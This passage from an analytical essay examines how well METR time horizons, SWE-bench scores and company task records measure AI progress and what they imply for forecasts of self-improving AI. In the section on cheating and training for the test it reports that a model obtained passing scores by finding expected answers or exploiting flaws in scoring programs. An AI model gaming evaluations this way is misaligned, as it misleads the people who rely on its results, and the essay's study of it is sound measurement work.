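Marcus and Davis also object to the 50 per cent success rate, because few people would hire an assistant who fails half the time. These are the published horizons of five models at 50 and 80 per cent. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are the first that METR reported, as tdo recorded them, and the 80 per cent figure for Opus 4.6 follows from Barry's calculations.

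| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon grew about tenfold from o3 to Mythos, and the 80 per cent horizon grew about ninefold. A forecaster who requires 80 per cent success should therefore expect a later date but a similar rate of growth. The two horizons are not independent evidence, though, because METR reads both from the same two-parameter curve. METR's Kwa describes the 80 per cent figure as something of an afterthought.

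The method fails at 99 per cent reliability. If METR's curve for Opus 4.6 is extended that far, the model is 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person up to about 20 seconds. This figure means very little, because it comes from the part of the curve that a few odd failures distort most. It also depends on every task being fair. If 2 per cent of the tasks had broken instructions or wrong scoring rules, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its 99 per cent horizon would be zero. Kwa asks for about 300 tasks in each range of lengths because a model that is exactly 99 per cent reliable has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 different tasks without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on fewer tasks would be weak evidence that the model is more than 99 per cent reliable.

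METR's paid testers also failed in about half of their attempts at hour-long tasks. But many of them gave up out of boredom, lacked the right expertise or moved on to tasks that paid better, so this isn't a fair estimate of an employee's reliability. Marcus and Davis are right that an employer can't tell from a 50 per cent horizon what to delegate, and Kwa's list includes the same point. The 50 per cent mark is a good choice for tracking progress because METR can measure a model's ability most precisely there. Whether AI can replace people in work where mistakes are serious depends on success rates that nobody has measured on long tasks.

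### Cheating and training for the test

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model before Astra, has a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counts the attempts in which it cheated as failures, about 71 hours if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 hours if METR counts them as successes. Cheating here means getting a passing score without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring program.

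Counting a cheating attempt as a success is too generous, because a model that tricked the scoring program has not shown that it can do the work. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Leaving the attempts out works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, but it has more reason to cheat when it can't find an honest solution. For predicting useful work, the lowest figure is probably the safest, since an employer gets nothing from a program that only appears to pass its tests. The highest figure is also at least nine times as long as the longest task in TH1.1, so it depends more on the shape of the fitted curve than on anything the model did.

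To solve this problem, METR would have to find and close the loopholes rather than add more tasks. It did so for some tasks when it built TH1.1, but a more capable model may find loopholes that the designers missed.

Companies can also raise a model's score by training it on the test or on something similar. Witkin says about a third of the HCAST tasks have public solutions, which models have probably seen in training. METR's Barry counts fewer, 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in TH1.1. When he left out every published task, most models' 50 per cent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 per cent. Opus 4.6 was the main exception. So memorised answers can't explain much of the trend.

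But Barry's check would not detect training on similar tasks. METR has publicly described the topics of the HCAST tasks, and AI companies already train their models heavily on machine learning and cybersecurity problems for commercial reasons. Kwa admits that this is hard to avoid, because any task that a computer can score can also be used for training. The models really do get better at such tasks, but they may be improving more slowly at work that a computer can't score.

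### How far the errors would move a forecast

The next table shows these uncertainties in months, at the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months. Each row is based on the assumption that the change would affect today's best model as much as it affected the models and people in the studies above.

| Change to the measurement | Effect on the horizon | Effect on the forecast date |
|---|---|---|
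| A different success curve | up to 35% shorter | up to 2 months later |
| Correcting for errors in human times | 25 to 40% shorter | 1.5 to 2.7 months later |
| Using either end of the interval for Opus 4.6 | 2.4 times shorter to 5.5 times longer | 4.5 months later to 9 months earlier |
| Requiring 80% success | 5 to 11 times shorter | 8 to 12 months later |
| Timing people who know the project | 5 to 18 times shorter | 8 to 15 months later |
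| Counting cheating as failure, not success | more than 24 times shorter | more than 16 months later |

Several of these changes could apply at once and together delay a forecast by two years or more, but none of them would reverse the trend. The best models' horizons have grown from seconds to many hours since 2019, and the doubling time is between about three and seven months for every starting year and set of tasks that METR has used. Witkin goes too far when he says that the chart provides almost no evidence about where AI is heading. As one reader replied to him at Transformer, it contains some signal.

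The horizon of any single model is far less certain, and so are small changes in the rate of growth. METR's data can't show whether the horizon now doubles every three months or every four, and forecasters who expect each doubling to be shorter than the last need much finer measurements. Going from 40 hours to a working year takes 5.6 doublings, so the difference between three and four months per doubling moves the forecast date by almost six months. A working year is more than 60 times as long as the longest task in TH1.1, so a forecast that reaches that far depends mostly on the assumption that longer tasks will keep getting harder for AI at the same rate.

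## Whether coding scores stand for usable software

Forecasts based on METR's chart assume that a model that completes a benchmark task could also do useful work of the same kind. On most coding benchmarks, completing a task means writing code that passes automated tests. A software company also needs other programmers to accept the code, and someone to then turn it into a program that people use.

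### How SWE-bench works

The tasks in SWE-bench, the best-known test of AI coding, come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. When someone reports a bug there, a programmer can propose a fix in a pull request, a set of changes for others to check. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge it into the official code.

Each task starts from a real, already resolved bug report in one of 12 projects written in Python. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code. The patch must pass all of the task's tests, which the model isn't shown. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others already pass and check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

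In 2023 the best model solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified. The best models solved 40 to 52 per cent of these in early 2025 and 80.9 per cent by February 2026. Part of the rise since 2023 comes from switching to a fairer set of tasks, but the gain since early 2025 does not.

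### OpenAI's audits

By early 2026 the rise had slowed to six percentage points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks were to blame. At least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

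The most common fault was that tests required details missing from the bug report. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for extra features. In one case, a programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the task described only one of them but tested all three.

About 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the set, are faulty, while Epoch AI had estimated 5 to 10 per cent. A model that solved every fair task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 per cent. The best score was already close to that, so the slowdown in scores is poor evidence that coding ability was levelling off.

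OpenAI also found that answers had leaked into training data, because the 12 projects are public and companies train their models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. All three could reproduce parts of some original fixes or bug reports word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when it was given only the task's identifier.

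Remembered answers help most on faulty tasks, where the tests require something nobody could work out from the report. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months. Memory alone could produce a gain of that size, but this doesn't prove that the gain was false, because older models may have remembered some of the same answers.

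OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best result on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

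If that estimate is right, a model that solved every sound task would score 70 per cent from those tasks alone, so at least ten of the 80.3 points came from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, which raises scores, as do leaked answers. Strict tests lower them. Broken tasks could account for at most about 30 of the 57 points gained, and only if the models had gone from failing all of them to passing all of them.

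### Patches that maintainers would merge

Even sound tests don't check everything a maintainer cares about. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026) had four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects review 296 patches by AI models. They judged the patches as they would real pull requests, without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68 per cent of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a raw rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

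Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Many rejected patches were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or did not properly fix the bug.

METR then worked out time horizons, in minutes of human work, for the study's five models, first counting every patch that passed the tests and then only those that maintainers would merge.

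| Model | Patch passes the tests | Maintainer would merge it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

These figures are rough, because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length, but the gap between the columns is large. If the same sixfold gap applied to METR's main chart and stayed constant, it would delay a forecast by about 2.6 doublings, or nine to ten months at the recent rate.

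A widening gap between test scores and maintainers' judgments would matter more. The adjusted scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly when maintainers judged the patches, which may mean that models were learning to pass tests faster than to write good code. METR considers this weak evidence. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time, and in one of the three projects the maintainer-judged scores rose faster.

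The study also put the models at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the problems, and the newest model it tested dates from September 2025. The result therefore shows how good unrevised patches are, and leaves open what a model could produce after feedback.

### METR's trials with developers

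If many patches need more work, AI may save programmers less time than it seems to. METR tested this in an early 2025 trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (interval 2 to 39 per cent), yet the developers believed it had made them faster.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, but the developers' mistake about how AI affected their speed is still relevant. METR (2025) considered it a much more robust finding than the slowdown. Some forecasts of AI progress rely on engineers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, and these developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

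A second trial used newer tools. *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026) reports that developers from the first trial now took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Some people online announced the first result as an 18 per cent boost to productivity, but *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) points out that METR thought the data too compromised to be reliable.

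Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the trial or kept certain tasks out of it. These were probably the cases where AI helped most. For example, if AI halves the time a developer needs for half of her work and makes no difference to the rest, it saves her 25 per cent of her time overall. But if she enters only the second kind of task because she won't risk having to do the first kind by hand, the trial shows no saving.

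METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower with coding agents*.

### From code to released software

Other researchers have counted what developers produce in their ordinary work. These studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what AI caused.

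*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

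Some of that increase might have happened anyway. When He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came with continued use. The later gain is harder to interpret because productive developers may use AI more.

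People don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total. The gain on adopting AI was 44 per cent in newer code and 12 per cent in code begun before 2022, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference may partly explain why METR's first trial, on mature projects, found a slowdown.

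Checking the code became the bottleneck, as each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84 per cent of pull requests. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of the changes, but that measure misses defects not yet noticed. He and colleagues regard the company as a nearly ideal setting, since its developers could use AI tools without a spending limit, and treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

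A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), examined what happens after code is merged, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows its estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version of a program packaged for people to use.

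| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, has not increased in any of the four. Either the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

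Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which every stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for illustration, the standard formula is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the output of the AI-assisted stage, H is human effort and Y is the result. If A and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling A while H stays the same raises Y by 21 per cent. However large A becomes, Y never rises by more than 26 per cent.

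That ceiling exists only while people do the later work. The company that He and colleagues studied was already handing much of its reviewing to AI, so the 30 per cent should not be taken as permanent. Releases are a crude measure, because a release with ten new features counts the same as a release with one. The study also excludes software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of AI's output.

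### The Bun port

The strongest example of what AI can do in software is the rewriting of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that translating Bun's 535,496 lines of code by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. He did it in 11 days in May with a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

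Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. Two other copies checked every piece of new code, seeing only the changes and looking for reasons they were wrong. When the same mistake kept appearing, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code himself. He merged the result once it had passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms. On one of them, the suite had 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million separate checks.

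The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner lists 19 known bugs that it introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old ones that it fixed. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a reason to present the work favorably. But Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found evidence of this in his own copy.

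Three engineers working for a year put in about 6,000 hours, which is 150 times the horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra. But no model did 6,000 hours of work by itself. Sumner divided up the job and spent most of the 11 days watching for problems. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely attributes the success to an engineer who knew the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and a willingness to spend a lot on computing. The old program also defined almost everything the new one should do.

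Even these tests missed some faults. In one case, Claude had left a placeholder number in the code that cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests didn't catch this because none of them exceeded the new limit, as real projects did.

### What follows from a higher score

Suppose a model's score on a benchmark like SWE-bench rises from 40 to 80 per cent, and maintainers would accept half of the passing patches at either level. Out of every 100 attempts, the number of usable patches doubles from 20 to 40, but so does the number that pass the tests but aren't good enough. Maintainers now have to read 80 patches to find the 40 they want. If they have no more time for reviewing than before, they will merge about as many patches as they used to.

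A higher score is therefore good evidence that AI can fix more small, well-described bugs, provided the gain is larger than flawed tasks and leaked answers could explain. It also suggests that work like the Bun port will get cheaper, because the tests for such work cover nearly everything the owner wants. For most software, forecasters can't use the rise in the score to calculate how much more useful software people will get, because that depends on how quickly a person or an AI system can decide which code is worth keeping.

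## Whether progress on checkable tasks carries over to judgment and real work

Deciding which code is worth keeping is hard to automate because no program can score the decision. Writing code that passes tests is a checkable task, meaning that a computer can quickly verify success. AI companies improve their models largely by having them practise such tasks, and METR's chart is based almost entirely on them. Forecasters who use the chart to predict AGI assume that the gains will carry over to work that is harder to check.

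Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can mark millions of attempts at mathematics problems with known answers. It can't do the same for choices of research direction, because people may need a year to find out whether a choice was good and may still disagree. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (2025) that new reasoning models had advanced particularly on complex problems with easily verified answers. In the first nine months of 2025, the best score on the FrontierMath problems rose from about 10 to 25 per cent, largely without bigger training runs.

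Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can score. Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score all of METR's tasks, which leaves less room for value judgments. None of them involves working or competing with other agents, and few require using a limited resource sparingly or penalize mistakes heavily.

### A constant gap or a growing one

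The coding trend could still predict progress in other work, even if AI is much worse at that work. If both time horizons double at the same rate, the other work stays a fixed number of months behind, but if its horizon doubles more slowly, the gap grows. When coding doubles every d₁ months, other work doubles every d₂ months and the gap today is k₀, the gap after t months is

k = k₀ × 2^(t/d₁ − t/d₂).

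The next table starts from a two-hour horizon for less checkable work.

| Doubling time | Wait for a one-month horizon | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 23 months | 36 months |
| 7 months | 45 months | 70 months |
| 12 months | 77 months | 120 months |

In an online discussion of *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), an essay by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, one participant expected AI to improve more slowly on benchmarks closer to economic output. Thomas Kwa of METR predicted instead that such benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that AI would improve on them at similar rates. However, he had already found that the rate of improvement varied significantly between fields.

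### Why the horizon varies so much

METR later found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for visual computer use were much shorter, partly because the models had poor vision. METR (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The result for mathematics is evidence that ability carries over from one field to another. But a computer can check answers in both coding and mathematics, and companies train their models heavily on both, so the result is weak evidence about fields where neither is true. Checkability also doesn't fully explain the result for computer use, since a program can usually check whether an agent clicked the right button, so other things must also affect how well AI does a task.

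Ho asks why so much office work remained unautomated in 2025 if AI could do hour-long tasks. Most emails, for example, take less than an hour to write. His first answer is that the time horizon depends on the field. He repeats a calculation by the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who imagined METR's chart with chess as the task. By the early 1990s, chess programs would have had horizons of hours or even a day, and today's programs would have horizons of decades. The calculation relies on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but it illustrates how misleading a horizon measured in a single field can be. Some researchers once thought that solving chess would take them most of the way to human-level AI.

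The comparison is a little unfair to language models, since a chess program can only play chess. A model that writes code can also write a letter or plan a trip, so at least some of its ability is general. But even within computer work, Ho found large differences. On OSWorld, a set of simple tasks like changing a setting, people succeeded about 73 per cent of the time and typically needed under two minutes. The best AI scored a little over 40 per cent, at a time when its horizon on METR's tasks was about an hour.

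Ho also points to the need for reliability, which shortens any time horizon, and the need for context. An AI can write a good email in seconds if it knows what the email should say. But to answer a message about a project, it may need to know what two people agreed over lunch and how frank the sender likes to be. Supplying that information could require companies to record conversations and change how they work. METR's tasks avoid this problem because the instructions contain everything a newcomer needs.

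Splitting a long job into short tasks also requires context. Whoever splits it must tell each worker enough about the rest of the job, and must work out which piece caused the trouble when the whole thing fails. The shorter the pieces, the more of the job consists of this coordination. This undermines the argument that automation will be rapid because every long job consists of actions that take a second or so. Ho calls it absurd to conclude from this that an AI that could do any one-second task could do any job.

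Models can do some of the coordination themselves by reasoning in writing before they answer, which seems to account for much of their recent progress. Researchers reported in June 2026 that when models had to answer without written reasoning, their time horizon doubled only every 373 days, compared with METR's doubling time of 131 days since 2023. Companies train written reasoning mostly on checkable problems, but it may still help with other work, just as writing helps people think more clearly about all sorts of decisions.

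### METR's tests of judgment

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that need judgment, since researchers spend much of their time deciding what to try and whether an argument is good. Newsroom America describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments.

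METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But METR rated the latest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These findings can both be true if the bar is lower than usefulness, as with a job applicant whose sample work is competent but not something the company would sell.

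A model can therefore improve a good deal before it produces anything useful. Suppose METR scores designs in points, a model's scores vary around their average with a standard deviation of one point, and a useful design must score at least two points above the bar. If the scores follow a bell curve and average two points below the bar, about one design in 30,000 is useful. That rises to one in 44 when the average reaches the bar, and to one in six when the average is one point above it. These numbers are invented, but they show why a count of zero does not rule out progress, and why useful designs could become common soon after the first one appears.

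Forecasters can't use METR's ratings to predict how soon models will move from "clearly below" to "borderline above", because nobody knows how many hours of human work separate the two. The ratings also depend on the opinions of a few experts. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

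TasteVal is an attempt to benchmark "research taste", or judgment in choosing experiments. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 18 November, has the top score and is above the earlier trend. An OpenAI employee called the result shocking and concluded that taste would not hold back self-improvement. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects that the test measures experimental design more than taste, and reports that the writer Gwern found serious problems with it. Companies can also train for a benchmark once it has an answer key for good taste, which makes a higher score weaker evidence about choices outside the test.

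Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, in interviews, OpenAI researchers working on GPT-6 Astra's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These are only a few recollections, and people can easily misjudge where an idea came from, but they suggest that models have started to contribute to decisions that nobody can score automatically.

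### A checkable goal that needs new ideas

A task with a clear score can still be hard for AI if raising the score takes new ideas. METR tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes in 82 recorded improvements.

METR estimated that people spend roughly 16 hours on each further 1 per cent of speed, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Most of that time goes on ideas that fail. Six AI models then each started from a recent record, with up to $10,000 for computing and running costs. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent, which people would have achieved for about $2,500 and $3,750.

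The contest's maintainer thought the project could use about 70 per cent of the models' ideas, but found many of them not very original. The cost of progress by people is a rough estimate, and both companies have released stronger models since. Still, the agents got little out of a budget that would have paid for about 4 per cent of progress by people, and a lack of feedback doesn't explain this, because they could measure every attempt.

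### Trials on ordinary work

In November, Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Trials by other users that month were just as uneven.

Thirty people at Every, a company that gets new models before their release, tried GPT-6.2 Astra on their own coding, writing and design. None of them switched to it as their main model. They found its writing worse than its predecessor's and said it stopped too early when building whole programs. Most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative, although people who gave the model hard mathematics problems were often delighted. He concludes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

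Meanwhile, its scores on checkable tasks had gone up. It scored 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3, up from 62.7 for the first GPT-6 Astra, and 100 per cent with the Provider Adapter. If users are right that its judgment got worse, then checkable ability improved while judgment declined. But reactions in the first week also reflect the model's manners and users' habits, and Altman admitted that OpenAI had more to do to make the new models nice to work with. One user said that the model at first refused his requests but became good after an update, which suggests that some of the complaints were about problems OpenAI could fix quickly.

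Ethan Mollick, who writes One Useful Thing, a newsletter about using AI, had a better experience with Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls the model "almost" that. He asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a game console. It used the code of two other programs to work out how to control the lights, then wrote six games suited to the lights, all on the first try.

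Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which parks and water systems local governments plan to build. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. METR's tasks leave out this kind of open-ended work. The plan sounds sensible, but nobody will know whether it is good until they see whether customers pay for the service. The games are better evidence of what the model can do, because Mollick could see at once whether they worked.

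### Research tasks inside OpenAI

The largest body of evidence on real work comes from AI companies' records of their own researchers' tasks. OpenAI breaks down its agents' success rates by kind of work, and so do *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rows below mix broad categories with specific tasks, so they may overlap.

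| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

The order of this table is almost the reverse of what we would expect if AI were simply good at checkable work and bad at the rest, which would put code near the top and communication near the bottom. This is probably partly because agents do better at short tasks, and answering a question takes less time than building an environment. Standards also differ. A summary with a clumsy paragraph can be good enough, but code that serves millions of users must be fast and almost free of mistakes. OpenAI's researchers also complain that agents lack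 research taste and that finished work can contain hidden errors that take people a long time to correct, so some of the successes in the table may be less complete than they look.

### Naam's argument

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what AI can do at work. He estimates the task length at which agents succeed 80 per cent of the time. His estimate for OpenAI is about 16 minutes, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. For Google, which published similar data with its Gemini Argon model, it is about nine minutes.

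He compares these with the horizons that METR's tasks would imply. Among the models METR has tested, the 80 per cent horizon doubles with roughly every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so he can estimate a new model's horizon from its index score. The estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, the horizon in the original "AI 2027" scenario is more than 100 times too long.

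For OpenAI, the factor of 33 implies that current models would have an 80 per cent horizon of about nine hours on METR's tasks. That is a little high, since METR's curves suggest 3.5 to 8 hours for a model with GPT-6 Astra's reported 50 per cent horizon of 40 hours. The gap would then be 13 to 30 times, which is still very large.

Much of the gap may come from how people measure task length. METR times skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's own staff on the staff's tasks. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who already know the code, OpenAI would assign far fewer hours to the same task than METR would. Naam accepts that this could explain a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of three or four times. A factor of 18 would shrink OpenAI's gap to less than two times. But a company that wants to replace its researchers has to compare AI with those researchers, not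 with newcomers, so OpenAI's hours are the better guide to automation even if the models are no worse than METR found.

The two measures also define success differently. METR lets an agent work until it submits an answer or runs out of resources. OpenAI counts a success only if the agent finishes without help. In September, people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. If a researcher interrupts after ten minutes to save time, OpenAI's measure counts the task as a failure, even though the agent might have finished it alone.

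Another difference is that METR gives every model the same tasks, while researchers choose which tasks to give agents. Suppose that in spring, agents succeed at 60 per cent of routine tasks and 20 per cent of open-ended ones, and researchers give them nine routine tasks for every open-ended one. The overall success rate is 56 per cent. By autumn the agents succeed at 75 and 40 per cent, but researchers trust them more and give them equal numbers of each. The overall rate rises only to 57.5 per cent, even though the agents have improved at both kinds of task. Researchers could also learn to avoid tasks that agents do badly, which would make progress look faster than it is. OpenAI warns that changes in what people delegate may explain some of its reported gains.

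### Whether the gap is widening

Naam's most important claim, which he bases on the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI, is that the gap grows every month. METR's curve, fitted to OpenAI's success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks, gives a rough check:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
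| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The two rows differ widely because agents got much better at long tasks, which flattened the curve but left its upper end almost where it was. At 80 per cent, growth is slow, as Naam found. But OpenAI's agents succeeded less than half the time on both groups of tasks, so the 80 per cent figures come from extending the curve far beyond the data. If agents had completed 48 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October instead of 46, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 26 minutes, and its doubling time about seven months. Naam's estimate is firmer than this one because he had monthly data, but it's risky to base a growth rate on the 80 per cent horizon alone.

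The 50 per cent horizon, which is close to what OpenAI measured, gives a milder version of the same result. It grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would grow 3.9-fold. The gap between OpenAI's tasks and METR's therefore widened by almost half, unless researchers were handing over harder work. If both trends continued, the gap would nearly double every year.

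## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A singularity in Good's sense could happen despite a gap between benchmarks and real work, because AI would have to become very good at only one kind of real work, designing better AI. So if Altman and Musk mean runaway self-improvement when they say the singularity has begun, their claim depends mainly on what is happening inside a few AI companies.

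### When a speed-up sustains itself

AI can speed up research without setting off runaway acceleration, because the research also gets harder. Researchers can find each idea only once, and they tend to find the easy ones early. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicate text from training data, a simple improvement that companies have already made. The acceleration sustains itself only if each gain in AI's abilities speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the next gain.

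Suppose a company with fixed staff and computing power improves its AI in equal steps. The first step takes 12 months, and each later step needs 20 per cent more research than the one before. The table gives the length of each step in months.

| Step | No help from AI | AI doubles research speed once, after step 1 | AI adds 10% to research speed after every step | AI adds 30% to research speed after every step |
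|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 13.1 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 17.3 | 8.6 | 14.3 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 20.7 | 10.4 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 24.9 | 12.4 | 17.0 | 8.7 |

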